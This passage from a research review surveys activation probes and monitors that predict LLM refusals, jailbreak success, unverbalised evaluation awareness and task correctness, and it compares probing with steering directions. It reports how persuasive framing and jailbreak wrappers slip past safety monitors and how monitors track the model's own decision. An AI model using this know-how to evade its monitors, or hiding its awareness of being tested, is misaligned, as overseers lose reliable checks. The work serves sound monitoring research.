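At the stricter nominal false-alarm rates of 0.1% and 1%, the threshold was higher than every score on the JailbreakBench prompts, so the filter blocked none of them.

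### Evaluation awareness

The gap between label and act also appears in work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a prompt is a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its reply whenever it recognises a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign labels each reply.

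That label often does not match the source of the prompt. When the system prompt reminded the model of its trained identity, the sign appeared in 99.7% of replies to MMLU questions but only 5.0% of replies to harmful requests from HarmBench, although both are test sets. It appeared in 14.8% of replies to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations. A probe that learned to recognise prompts from test sets would therefore predict the wrong label for almost all of HarmBench.

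Donnelly and colleagues tried ten linear probes, four built from prompts that state whether the model is under evaluation and six from reasoning in which the original model did or did not mention a test. None reliably predicted whether the sign would appear.

This is weaker evidence than the jailbreak results. Donnelly and colleagues fitted the probes to the original model and applied them to the fine-tuned one, so changes in the activations may explain some of the failure. The model was also trained to use the sign, and may not use it every time it recognises a test.

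### Training on outcomes

Although the harmfulness score failed, the model's activations do contain information about success. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the same internal features, using the model's actual outcomes as labels. In cross-validation, it had an AUC of 0.930 on the wrapped harmful requests. If it blocked as many of these requests as the 5% filter did, about 4 of the remaining 65 would lead to a harmful reply, instead of 23.

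Part of the 0.930 AUC reflects the type of wrapper. Scoring each prompt by its wrapper type's success rate, without using the request, gave an AUC of about 0.77. When Luo and colleagues left one wrapper type out of training and tested on it, the AUC was 0.875, with an interval from 0.800 to 0.939, so the classifier had learned more than which types work. That conclusion depends on the judge. With the second judge's labels the AUC was 0.883, but that judge counted only 14 successes, too few to separate the effect of the request from that of the wrapper type.

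On 350 prompts from WildJailbreak, 133 of which succeeded, the outcome-trained classifier's AUC was 0.725 and the harmfulness score's was 0.359. The 0.725 appears to come from cross-validation within WildJailbreak, so it isn't evidence that a classifier trained on one set of attacks works on another. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work on the same Llama model in which probes trained on success labels ranked some unfamiliar attack families worse than chance. Training on outcome labels gives the classifier the right target, which is whether an attack succeeds, but the result still needs testing on new attacks.

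Probes trained on outcome labels can also predict behaviour while a model is still reasoning. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained a linear probe on activations from the reasoning to predict whether the final response would be safe. The probe made accurate predictions from early parts of the reasoning, and this held across several model families and safety benchmarks.

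### Probes for future behaviour

Kortukov and colleagues used a finer label for their linear probes, the behaviour rate they measured by resampling after each sentence. The probes' binarised accuracy, the share of predictions on the same side of 50% as the measured rate, ranged from 64% to 91%. It was above 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour, and highest for refusal.

The average absolute error was roughly 0.2 to 0.3 for the three multiple-choice behaviours and 0.1 to 0.2 for refusal, prompt injection and sycophancy. Using small neural networks as probes reduced the error by only a few hundredths, so a linear probe captures most of the signal that these more flexible probes can.

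Binarised accuracy is hard to interpret when a behaviour is rare. In one set of 100 test prompts, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking answer in only 7.7% of its normal responses. At most about 15% of those prompts can have a rate above one half, so always predicting "unlikely" would be right for at least about 85% of them. The absolute errors are better evidence, because the probes' errors were much lower than those from always predicting the average rate, in every combination.

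Kortukov and colleagues asked whether a probe that recognises behaviour in a finished answer can also predict that behaviour during the reasoning. They trained an otherwise identical probe only on activations from the final answer, and tested both probes on the early, middle and late parts of the reasoning. The probe trained on final answers predicted future behaviour much less well for all six behaviours. The gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning and roughly disappeared in the answer. This matters because many steering directions come from finished answers, and because Kortukov and colleagues later use a probe to choose between candidate sentences during the reasoning.

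The paper concludes that models represent past and future behaviour differently, but there are simpler explanations for its result. By the time the answer appears, the behaviour rate is usually close to 0 or 1. A probe trained only on such labels tends to make extreme predictions, which raises its absolute error early in the reasoning, when the true rate may be close to one half. Activations in reasoning may also differ from activations in answers by a constant amount, which could move predictions to the wrong side of one half even if the probe ranked the sentences well. Neither problem would change the AUC, which the paper doesn't report. The result is a good reason to retrain a finished-answer probe before using it for prediction, but it is weaker evidence that the model has two separate representations.

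### Predicting success before the reply

Success at maths or coding is easier to label than refusal because a program can check the answer. In a February 2026 study, Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem. The probes used activations from the last few tokens of the chat template, before the model generated anything. The study tested small Qwen models, a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and gpt-oss-20b at three reasoning settings.

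One of their datasets allows a direct comparison between a label on the prompt and the model's own results. It contains about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, with difficulty scores estimated from the students' answers. Probes for human difficulty had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with those scores. The correlations for the models' own success rates were much lower, at 0.40 to 0.64, even for the Qwen models, whose measured rates have little noise.

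At all three reasoning settings of gpt-oss-20b, however, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted the model's failures better than the human difficulty scores did. A tester who compared the probes only by how well each fit its own labels would have chosen the worse predictor of failure.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that success becomes harder to predict as the model reasons for longer. For gpt-oss-20b's majority answer among five samples, the average AUC over three maths benchmarks fell from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high. The results for individual test sets are much less consistent:

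| Test set | Problems | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |

The average covers MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. At high reasoning, the model failed only two of the 30 AIME problems, so the AUC of 0.375 depends on where those two problems rank. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77, and MATH shows no decline. The AMC result is better evidence that longer reasoning can weaken the signal, because it covers thousands of problems and the decline appears at each step.

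The apparent effect of the decoding rule has the same weakness. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average AUC was higher with greedy decoding than with a majority vote of five, but on MATH the AUCs were nearly identical, at 0.837 and 0.838. Most of the difference comes from AIME, where the model solved two problems with greedy decoding and five by majority vote. Qwen2.5-1.5B showed the opposite pattern, but it solved no AIME problems with greedy decoding, which leaves that AUC undefined, and only one by majority vote. These averages are therefore weak evidence of how much the decoding rule changes the AUC.

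On coding problems, the target was whether the model produced at least one correct solution in five attempts. AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91 for two small Qwen coding models and 0.67 to 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b.

A probe trained on outcome labels can still depend on the dataset that supplied them. At gpt-oss-20b's low reasoning setting, a probe trained on MATH had an AUC of 0.845 on MATH and 0.710 on GSM8K. A probe trained on GSM8K had an AUC of 0.761 on GSM8K and 0.662 on MATH. Both datasets consist of maths problems, and the model and decoding rule were the same.

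Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to choose a model for each problem, weighing the predicted chance of success against cost. On MATH, they report matching the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning for about 70% less. Much of that saving is available without a probe:

| Choice of model on MATH | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning | 91.4% | $11.78 |
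| Chosen by the probes, at one cost setting | 91.7% | $10.35 |

Compared with always using medium reasoning, the probes saved about 12% and gained 0.3 percentage points of accuracy.

A signal that predicts success before the reply can get a high AUC entirely from differences in task difficulty. In the agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, each task's failure rate alone gave a pooled AUC of up to 0.945.

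Once the model starts reasoning, its activations may also carry information about the individual attempt. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this in models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to predictions across questions when the baseline already included question difficulty. They could still separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question, so a probe that looks redundant when tested across questions may help choose between attempts.

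## Does the signal add anything to the text and to the model's own output?

A probe that predicts refusal well may still be redundant, because the text of the request or the probabilities the model gives to the first word of its reply might predict refusal just as well. A tester therefore has to compare the probe with classifiers that use only the request's text and with predictions based on the model's own output.

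### Baselines that see only the text

The usual text baseline is a TF-IDF classifier. It counts how often each vocabulary word occurs in a prompt and scales down the counts of words that are common across prompts. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes this as the same kind of classifier as the probe, with word counts in place of activations. The paper also tested word pairs, sequences of three to five characters and prompt length alone, and used the character sequences as its baseline because they did best.

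A sentence-embedding classifier is usually harder to beat. It represents each request as a vector from a small, separate language model, so two requests can be close together even if they share no words. Both classifiers should be trained on the same rows as the probe, because otherwise a difference in training data could explain the result.

A model computes its activations from the prompt, and a representation can't hold more information about a task than its input, as *Don't Ask* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work on probing. When a probe beats a text baseline, the activations therefore don't contain more information than the text, but a simple classifier may be able to extract it from them more easily.

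A probe with a high AUC may add little to what a text baseline can already predict. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports an AUC of 0.944 for a probe that separates questions Qwen3-1.7B refused from questions it answered wrongly. But every refused question was about events after the model's training cutoff, and nearly all such questions name a year, so the text already reveals a lot about which questions were refused. The probe's accuracy was higher than that of the strongest of four text baselines by 7.4 points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 points on Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the variation between folds.

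The best of 29 layers beat the best of four baselines by 3 points or less at predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct. Some of that margin may come from having more layers than baselines to choose from.

A probe that reads finished replies should be compared with a text baseline that also reads them. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained a TF-IDF classifier on replies and got AUCs of 0.84 and 0.88 on two datasets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0.91 and 0.97 for Gemma-3-12B-IT. The activation probes' AUCs were only 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama and 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma.

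Some probes clearly predict correctness better than methods that use only the text. *No Answer Needed* trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before the model generates anything, whether its answer will be correct. Across three model families, the probes also worked on other knowledge datasets and did better than baselines without access to activations. *Geometry of Confabulation* found that probes predicted correctness better than the text did by 21 to 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B on two public trivia datasets. The margins for the Qwen model were much smaller on the same data, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

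### The model's own output as a baseline

For refusal, the simplest output baseline adds up the probabilities of first tokens that often open a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "Unfortunately". It needs no training and, like a probe, only one pass over the prompt.

Goel and colleagues compared their probes for planted arithmetic errors with six measures of uncertainty computed from token probabilities. The best of these measures detected the errors with an AUC of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model, far below the probes. But the probes were near chance at predicting whether an error would make the final answer wrong, and the average surprisal (negative log-probability) of the generated tokens might do slightly better. Its AUC was about 0.41 to 0.42 on the two Llama models, so reversing its sign would give about 0.58 to 0.59, though the decision to reverse it would have to be made on separate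 data.

Previous replies to the same prompt are another baseline. Suppose prompts' true refusal rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One earlier reply then predicts whether the model will refuse next time with an AUC of 0.67. Counting the refusals in four earlier replies gives 0.77, and in ten gives 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.83. A probe with an AUC of 0.78 would therefore predict refusals slightly better than four sampled replies, using a fraction of the compute.

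### Judgment and plan

In October 2026, Mishra and colleagues tested 38 activation scores on 15 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They compared the scores with text classifiers, an independent safety classifier and the models' own refusals. Each score combines a method, a training set and a token position, which is either the last token of the user's instruction or the last template token before the reply. The methods include linear probes, small neural networks, refusal directions and Latent Guard, a monitor published in 2025. Latent Guard measures how much closer an activation is to the average for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones, then averages this difference over all layers.

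Mishra and colleagues write the score that a monitor on model $m$ gives to request $x$ as

$$s_m(x) = a_m J_m(x) + b_m P_m(x) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $J_m$ is a judgment of how harmful the request is, and $P_m$ represents the model's plan and rises with its probability of refusing. A model plausibly has something like a plan before it replies. Dong, Zhou and colleagues found in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* that activations on a prompt encode properties of the whole upcoming response, such as its length and its final multiple-choice answer.

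One harmless request in the study asks for synonyms of "happy" that the writer can "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answers it, and Latent Guard flags it only at the end of the instruction, apparently because of the violent word. Gemma-3-12B refuses it, and Latent Guard flags it only immediately before the reply. The first flag is an error about the request itself, while the second reflects the model's mistaken refusal.

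The weights $a_m$ and $b_m$ can't be estimated directly, because the model's plan depends on many of the same features that make a request look harmful. An AUC for harm doesn't help either, because models refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones on most data, so a signal that reflected only the judgment or only the plan would score well.

### Testing whether a score follows the model's decision

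Mishra and colleagues used 410 harmful and 638 harmless prompts on which the models often disagreed. They labelled refusals by matching phrases in one greedy reply per prompt.

The simplest test uses only harmful prompts. Latent Guard's score at the end of the instruction ranked refused prompts above answered ones with a median AUC of 0.71. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the same 200 examples reached 0.62 without access to the model. Some harmful requests are more obvious than others, and most models refuse the obvious ones, so the score's AUC alone doesn't show that it reflects the model's decision.

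A fairer test controls for how likely models in general are to refuse a request. For each prompt, Mishra and colleagues calculated the share of models from other developers that refused it. They then compared refused prompts only with answered prompts that had the same share. For Latent Guard measured at the end of the instruction, the AUC on harmful prompts fell from 0.71 to 0.59.

A logistic regression also predicted refusal from the score, the harm label and the share of other models that refuse. A positive coefficient on the score isn't proof of a plan, because the share records how many models refuse, not how strongly each leans towards refusal. On a second test set, Llama Guard 3 had a larger coefficient than the Latent Guard score taken at the end of the instruction, although Llama Guard 3 takes no input from the model whose refusals are being predicted.

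The third test avoids this problem by comparing two models on the requests that exactly one of them refused. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUC of model A's score for A's refusals on those requests, and $\pi_{BA}$ the AUC of B's score for B's refusals. The disagreement statistic is

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

Take four requests:

| Request | Refused only by | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
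| 1 | A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | A | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | B | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.6 |

A's score ranks A's refusals above A's answers in three of the four pairs, so $\pi_{AB} = 0.75$. Suppose the score does not depend on the model, so that B's scores are the same as A's. B refused exactly the requests that A answered, so every pair ranked correctly for A is ranked incorrectly for B, and $\pi_{BA} = 0.25$. The sum is 1 and $\Pi$ is 0. Any shared score gives $\Pi = 0$, however well it detects harm. With B's actual scores from the table, $\pi_{BA}$ is 0.75 and $\Pi$ is 0.5, because each model's scores tend to be higher on the requests that model refused.

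Only the refusal labels themselves would reach a $\Pi$ of 1. For comparison, the models' first-token refusal probabilities had a median $\Pi$ of 0.45 on these prompts. The analysis excludes two models because an audit found that most of their refusal labels were wrong on the requests where models disagreed.

The results for Latent Guard differ sharply between the two positions:

| Median result | End of the instruction | Just before the reply |
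|---|---|---|
| AUC for the model's own refusals, all prompts | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Same, harmful prompts only | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Same, harmful prompts with equal refusal by other models | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Disagreement statistic $\Pi$ | 0.04 | 0.23 |

At the end of the instruction, the score is nearly independent of the individual model's decision, though the interval for $\Pi$, 0.02 to 0.06, excludes zero. Most of its AUC of 0.81 for predicting refusal, shown in the first row, comes from what the models have in common. Just before the reply, the score varies with each model's own decision.

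The layer matters as well as the token position. Just before the reply, $\Pi$ was at most 0.01 in the first 30% of the layers and 0.23 to 0.26 in the last 30%. A tester who reads the right token at an early layer could therefore miss the decision.

A low $\Pi$ doesn't prove that a score contains only a judgment. If all the models share part of their plan, that part cancels out in the comparison too. Scores at the end of the instruction also showed some sign of the decision on harmless prompts, where six of the 15 models' scores still separated refusals from answers after controlling for other models.

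### Harm detection at the end of the instruction

A score that is independent of the model's decision could be a valuable safety check if it detects harm well. Mishra and colleagues tested harm detection on 2,248 reworded requests. They disguised the harmful ones with slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments or jailbreak wrappers. Some of the harmless ones had similar wrappers, and others contained violent-sounding words. Ordinary held-out prompts would have revealed little, because even TF-IDF had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 on them.

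The table gives medians over the 15 models. All trained detectors used the same 2,000 training examples per class, and the activation scores are from the end of the instruction. In the last column, each detector's false-alarm rate is matched to that of the model's own refusals.

| Detector | AUC for harm | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.81 | 31.5% |
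| Small neural-network probe | 0.81 | 36.0% |
| TF-IDF | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embedding, logistic regression | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Sentence embedding, small neural network | 0.81 | 34.9% |
| Llama Guard 3, no extra training | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusal | – | 32.1% |

Latent Guard was worse than TF-IDF at ranking harm. The published version, trained on 100 examples per class, did even worse, with a median AUC of 0.62, and scored below TF-IDF in all 15 models. TF-IDF had twenty times as much data in that comparison, but the table shows that extra data barely helps Latent Guard.

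The linear probe beat TF-IDF but roughly tied with logistic regression on sentence embeddings. Its clearest advantage was on persuasively framed requests, where its AUC was 0.11 higher than the embedding classifier's and it did better in every model.

The probe was also much better than the models' refusals at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones that contain alarming words. With the threshold set on only those harmless requests, the probe caught 47 percentage points more of the harmful requests at the median. But at that threshold it flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, while the models refused 4%. Most of the probe's advantage would be lost in traffic that contains both kinds of harmless request.

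### Harm detection just before the reply

Moving Latent Guard to the last template token, with the same 200 training examples as the published version, raised the median share of harmful requests it caught to 43.9%. The median gain over refusal was 7.4 points. This differs from the 11.8-point gap between 43.9% and refusal's median of 32.1% in the table because the gain was calculated for each model before taking the median. The gain ranged from −3.1 points on Llama-3-8B to 16.3 points on Gemma-3-27B, and its interval lay above zero for 12 models and below zero for none.

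Any gain over refusal has to come from harmful requests that phrase matching labelled as answered. Latent Guard flagged about 18% of these. An external language model audited 135 harmful requests with this label and found that only 13 had received harmful help. Most of the other replies were partial, sanitised or refusals in wording that the phrase matching missed. For example, when asked for statistics insulting blondes, Qwen3-8B said that no credible evidence supports the claim. Much of the gain is therefore an improvement over phrase matching, not over the model's actual behaviour as a signal.

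The audit sampled from all "answered" requests, not specifically those Latent Guard flagged. Mishra and colleagues also read the openings of 12 flagged replies and found that three or four complied outright. So the score catches some harmful compliance, but 12 openings are too few to estimate how much.

Further evidence suggests that the gain comes from the plan. When Mishra and colleagues trained linear probes at this position on more harm labels, the probes' median gain over refusal fell from 8.2 points with 100 examples per class to a loss of 2.5 points with 2,000, while $\Pi$ fell from 0.25 to 0.12. If the gain came from a judgment of harm, more labels should have increased it.

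The same pattern appears across all 38 scores. Scores with a $\Pi$ of at least 0.25 had median gains of 4 to 10 points over refusal, and no score with a $\Pi$ of 0.18 or less gained more than 3 points. Token position explains some of this, since the correlation between $\Pi$ and the gain is weaker among scores read at the same token.

The benefit of using these activations over the model's first-token probabilities depends on the task. Latent Guard was about as good as the first-token refusal probability at ranking a model's refused prompts above its answered ones within a harm class. It was 10.5 points better at catching harmful requests at the same false-alarm rate. One likely reason is that a hedged or sanitised reply often doesn't begin with a refusal word.

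### Why a good predictor can be a poor check

When the aim is to predict behaviour, it helps if the signal is close to the model's decision. Someone who wants to estimate with little compute whether a model will refuse should read a late layer just before the reply and look for a high $\Pi$. Mishra and colleagues recommend using a difference-of-means refusal direction at that position. A score for harm alone can be a bad substitute. Luo and colleagues found that theirs ranked successful attacks below failed ones.

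The same closeness to the model's plan is a defect in an independent safety check. A persuasive argument that lowers the model's probability of refusing also lowers the score, so the monitor tends to fail on the requests where it is most needed. A needless refusal causes a false alarm.

A monitor that is independent of the model's decision can also be a poor check. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found that every monitor it tested, including four that read only text, caught refused requests more often than answered ones. In Mishra and colleagues' data, 411 of the 750 persuasively framed harmful requests got an answer from Gemma-3-12B and passed both Llama Guard 3 and Latent Guard at either position.

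A better independent classifier can catch more of the harmful requests that the model answers. Mishra and colleagues also tried Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question. Given a written definition of harm, Jev caught 66.8% of the harmful requests at the matched false-alarm rate, including about half of those the models had answered. It requires a separate call for each prompt, and its developer hasn't disclosed its size or training data. Persuasion affected Jev too. At its default threshold, it missed 46% of the persuasively framed requests whose plain versions it had caught.

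The most informative measure of a monitor meant to check the model is therefore the share it catches of the harmful requests that the model actually answers, with a judge reading the full replies to decide which those are. Mishra and colleagues haven't yet reported this share with judged labels.

### Forecasting the activations of an answer

Another way to predict behaviour from the prompt is to forecast the activations of the answer and apply a probe to the forecast. He and Jiralerspong tested this in November 2026. They sampled four answers from Qwen3.5-9B to each of 500,000 user prompts and averaged the activations over each answer's tokens at one layer. They then trained networks to predict these averages from the prompt's activations. On new prompts from the same source, the best of their standard forecasts explained 87% of the variance in the mean answer activation. On two unfamiliar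 datasets, it explained 73% and 68%.

The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of actual answers and applied them to the forecasts to test whether the forecasts keep information about behaviour. The test used 532 prompts from WeirdChat, a collection of unexpected model behaviours, with four answers per prompt and labels from another language model. They compared the forecasts with a classifier that predicts behaviour directly from the prompt's activations and with the same kind of probe applied to the actual answer.

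One of the four types of forecast, a neural network's prediction of the average answer activation, had a higher area under the precision-recall curve than the direct classifier for all four groups of behaviour, including deception and self-harm, though some of the gains were small. On AUC, at least one type of forecast beat the direct classifier in every group, but a different type came first each time. Picking the best of four after the test overstates that result.

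The forecast can't contain more information than the prompt activations it comes from. Its advantage is probably that the forecasting network learned from half a million prompts without behaviour labels, whereas the direct classifier trained on only the 1,596 labelled WeirdChat prompts. Like any score computed before the reply, a forecast can't identify which of the four answers will be deceptive.

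He and Jiralerspong didn't compare the forecasts with a text-only classifier, but another of their results suggests that the comparison would be informative. Activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the answer activations of Qwen3.5-9B almost as well as Qwen3.5's own did, explaining 81% of the variance compared with 86%. For Gemma 4, a model from a different developer, the figures were 82% and 85%. Much of what these forecasts capture, such as the prompt's topic and the kind of answer it calls for, must therefore be available to any capable reader of the prompt. The cross-model test didn't include the behaviour probes, so it's unclear whether the information that predicts deception or self-harm is equally shared between models.

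## Why a direction that predicts behaviour may not change it

A probe can predict a model's behaviour better than any text classifier without offering a way to change it. This is because prediction depends on how activations differ between cases with and without the behaviour, while steering depends on how later layers respond when someone alters those activations. With some simple assumptions about the activations, we can calculate the gap between how well a direction predicts behaviour and how well it steers it.

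### The best direction for prediction

Suppose activations with the behaviour and activations without it both follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with the same covariance matrix $S$, and their means differ by $d$. A probe with weights $w$ gives an activation the score $w^{\top}h$. Draw one case from each group and subtract the score of the case without the behaviour from the other. The difference has mean $w^{\top}d$ and variance $2w^{\top}Sw$, because each score contributes a variance of $w^{\top}Sw$. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

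$$\text{AUC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^{\top}d}{\sqrt{2\,w^{\top}Sw}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

We can find the best weights by substituting $u = S^{1/2}w$. The fraction becomes $u^{\top}S^{-1/2}d \,/\, (\sqrt{2}\,\lVert u \rVert)$, which is greatest when $u$ points along $S^{-1/2}d$, so when $w = S^{-1}d$. The AUC is then $\Phi\big(\sqrt{d^{\top}S^{-1}d/2}\big)$. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (2026) points out that these weights are Fisher's linear discriminant, which dates from 1936. Marks and Tegmark's correction to the difference of means gives the same direction, and logistic regression approaches it given enough data of this kind.

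The formula uses only $d$ and $S$, and neither depends on what the model does with the activation afterwards. Let $g$ be the sensitivity of the behaviour to each entry of the activation. Adding a small step $\alpha w$ to the activation then changes the behaviour by about $\alpha g^{\top}w$, which can be close to zero even if $w$ has an AUC close to 1.

### A two-feature example

Suppose one feature causes refusal and another only accompanies it, for instance because the refused prompts in the data share a topic. The mean of each feature differs by 1 between refused and answered prompts. Within each group, the features are uncorrelated, and the variance is 1 for the causal feature and 0.04 for the accompanying one.

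The best probe weights each feature by its gap divided by its variance, so the two weights are in the ratio 1 to 25. For uncorrelated features, the AUC depends on the sum of the squared gaps, measured in standard deviations. *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (2026) gives the same formula. Here the gaps are 1 and 5 standard deviations, so the AUC is $\Phi(\sqrt{26/2})$, or 0.9998.

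| Direction | Weights (causal : accompanying) | AUC | Change in the causal feature per unit step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal feature alone | 1 : 0 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Difference of means | 1 : 1 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Best probe | 1 : 25 | 0.9998 | 0.04 |

The causal feature adds little to the best probe, since the accompanying feature alone also has an AUC of 0.9998. Moving the causal feature by 1, the full gap between the groups, takes a step of about 25 along the probe direction. That step also moves the accompanying feature by 25, or 125 of its standard deviations, and a real model would probably produce broken text long before that. Choosing outputs for a high probe score has a related weakness, because the score can rise through the accompanying feature alone. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law.

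The difference of means does much better here only because the two gaps are equal. If the accompanying feature had a gap of 10, a unit step along the difference of means would move the causal feature by just 0.1.

### Between the best probe and the difference of means

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether real models show this gap. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and computed a series of directions

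$$w_\lambda \propto (S + \lambda I)^{-1}d.$$

A small $\lambda$ gives a direction that fully accounts for the covariance, as the best probe does, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the difference of means. The truthfulness directions used answers to TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), and the sentiment directions used Yelp reviews.

A direction can seem to steer well just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the average change (KL divergence) in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 unrelated sentences.

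In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probes had a $\lambda$ close to the average within-group variance per dimension, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference of means had an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering was strongest when $\lambda$ was 10 to 316 times that variance, which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference of means. This effect is the change in the log-probability margin between the true answer and the best false one, so it doesn't measure how many answers became true.

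Most of the pattern can be explained by assuming that only the part of each step along the difference of means affects the behaviour. The probe directions had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means, and the limit on side effects allowed steps only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as along the difference of means. Across the series of directions, the steering effects predicted from this assumption had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 with the measured ones, but their exact values were less accurate. For truthfulness, the probe direction was predicted to have 38% of the difference of means' effect on Llama and 33% on Gemma, but the measured figures were 21% and 64%.

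The difference of means was not always the best direction for steering. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well, and directions between the two had 27% to 56% more effect. Most of that gain seems to come from using different texts for probing and steering, because it disappeared in two of the three models when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both. For truthfulness on Gemma, using the same texts reduced the effect of the difference of means from 0.56 to 0.19, and the direction near the best probe then steered 1.3 times as strongly.

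The order of the two optima was more consistent. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference of means as the best probes were. This count includes ties, so the two may not have been clearly separate in all 59 cases.

Predictive directions also transferred between models more reliably than steering directions. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text and used them to transfer both kinds of direction. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes, while transferred differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own differences of means. The maps were less accurate on the truthfulness and sentiment texts than on neutral text, which may explain some of the loss.

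### Steering towards correct answers

Correctness seems especially hard to steer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tried seven ways of choosing a direction in a model with 2.6 billion parameters:

- a probe's weight vector
- the same vector, rescaled to the size of the activations
- the difference between average activations for successful and unsuccessful answers
- the gradient of a probe's score
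- a small trained adapter derived from a classifier
- an adapter trained to make the correct answer more likely
- an adapter trained by reinforcement learning on a reward for the whole output

None of the interventions consistently changed the success rate on held-out questions, although they did affect the output, and stronger interventions had larger effects. The reinforcement-learning adapter raised the reward during training, but on 12 held-out tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size. These tests were too small to rule out modest gains. The study also took its probe directions from earlier work instead of using its own probe that could separate correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

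In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) ran a larger search on a much smaller model. They trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by combining up to six numbers to reach a target, with the ability to backtrack from dead ends. It solved 71% of the puzzles. Early in the solution, linear probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct, and by the end their AUC was about 0.94.

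The researchers steered with probe directions, with differences of means, and with vectors they had optimised directly to make a correct final answer more likely. The optimised vectors are an important control. If they had worked and the others had not, the fault would have been in how the researchers derived the directions. But they didn't help consistently either. In one comparison on 256 puzzles, they steered only at attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and changed these final answers:

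| Direction | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |
| Difference of means | 5 | 4 |
| Directly optimised | 5 | 3 |

For the difference of means, the net gain is 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to +3. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Steering at more points in the solution changed more answers, mostly for the worse. It also changed the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked, so the interventions did affect the model's behaviour.

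A likely reason is that a fixed vector can't contain the solution to a particular puzzle. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, the model can reach a target of 425 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75. Another puzzle needs different steps, but the steering vector is the same for both. The activations may indicate that a solution is going well only because the model has already found the right steps. Changing that indicator would then not help the model find them. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar failure on medical questions, where a probe could detect errors but fixed directions did not correct them.

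### Where steering works

Steering seems to work better on things a model can do in response to almost any prompt, such as refusing or saying that it doesn't know. Sadeghi and Becker also steered their three models towards "unknown" on PopQA, a set of factual questions. They looked at uncertain errors, questions on which the model never gave a correct answer in six attempts and rarely repeated its first wrong one. Steering turned many of these errors into abstentions:

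| Change in abstentions (percentage points) | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors, difference of means | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, best probe | +32 | +28 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Confident errors, difference of means | +5 | +4 | +2 |

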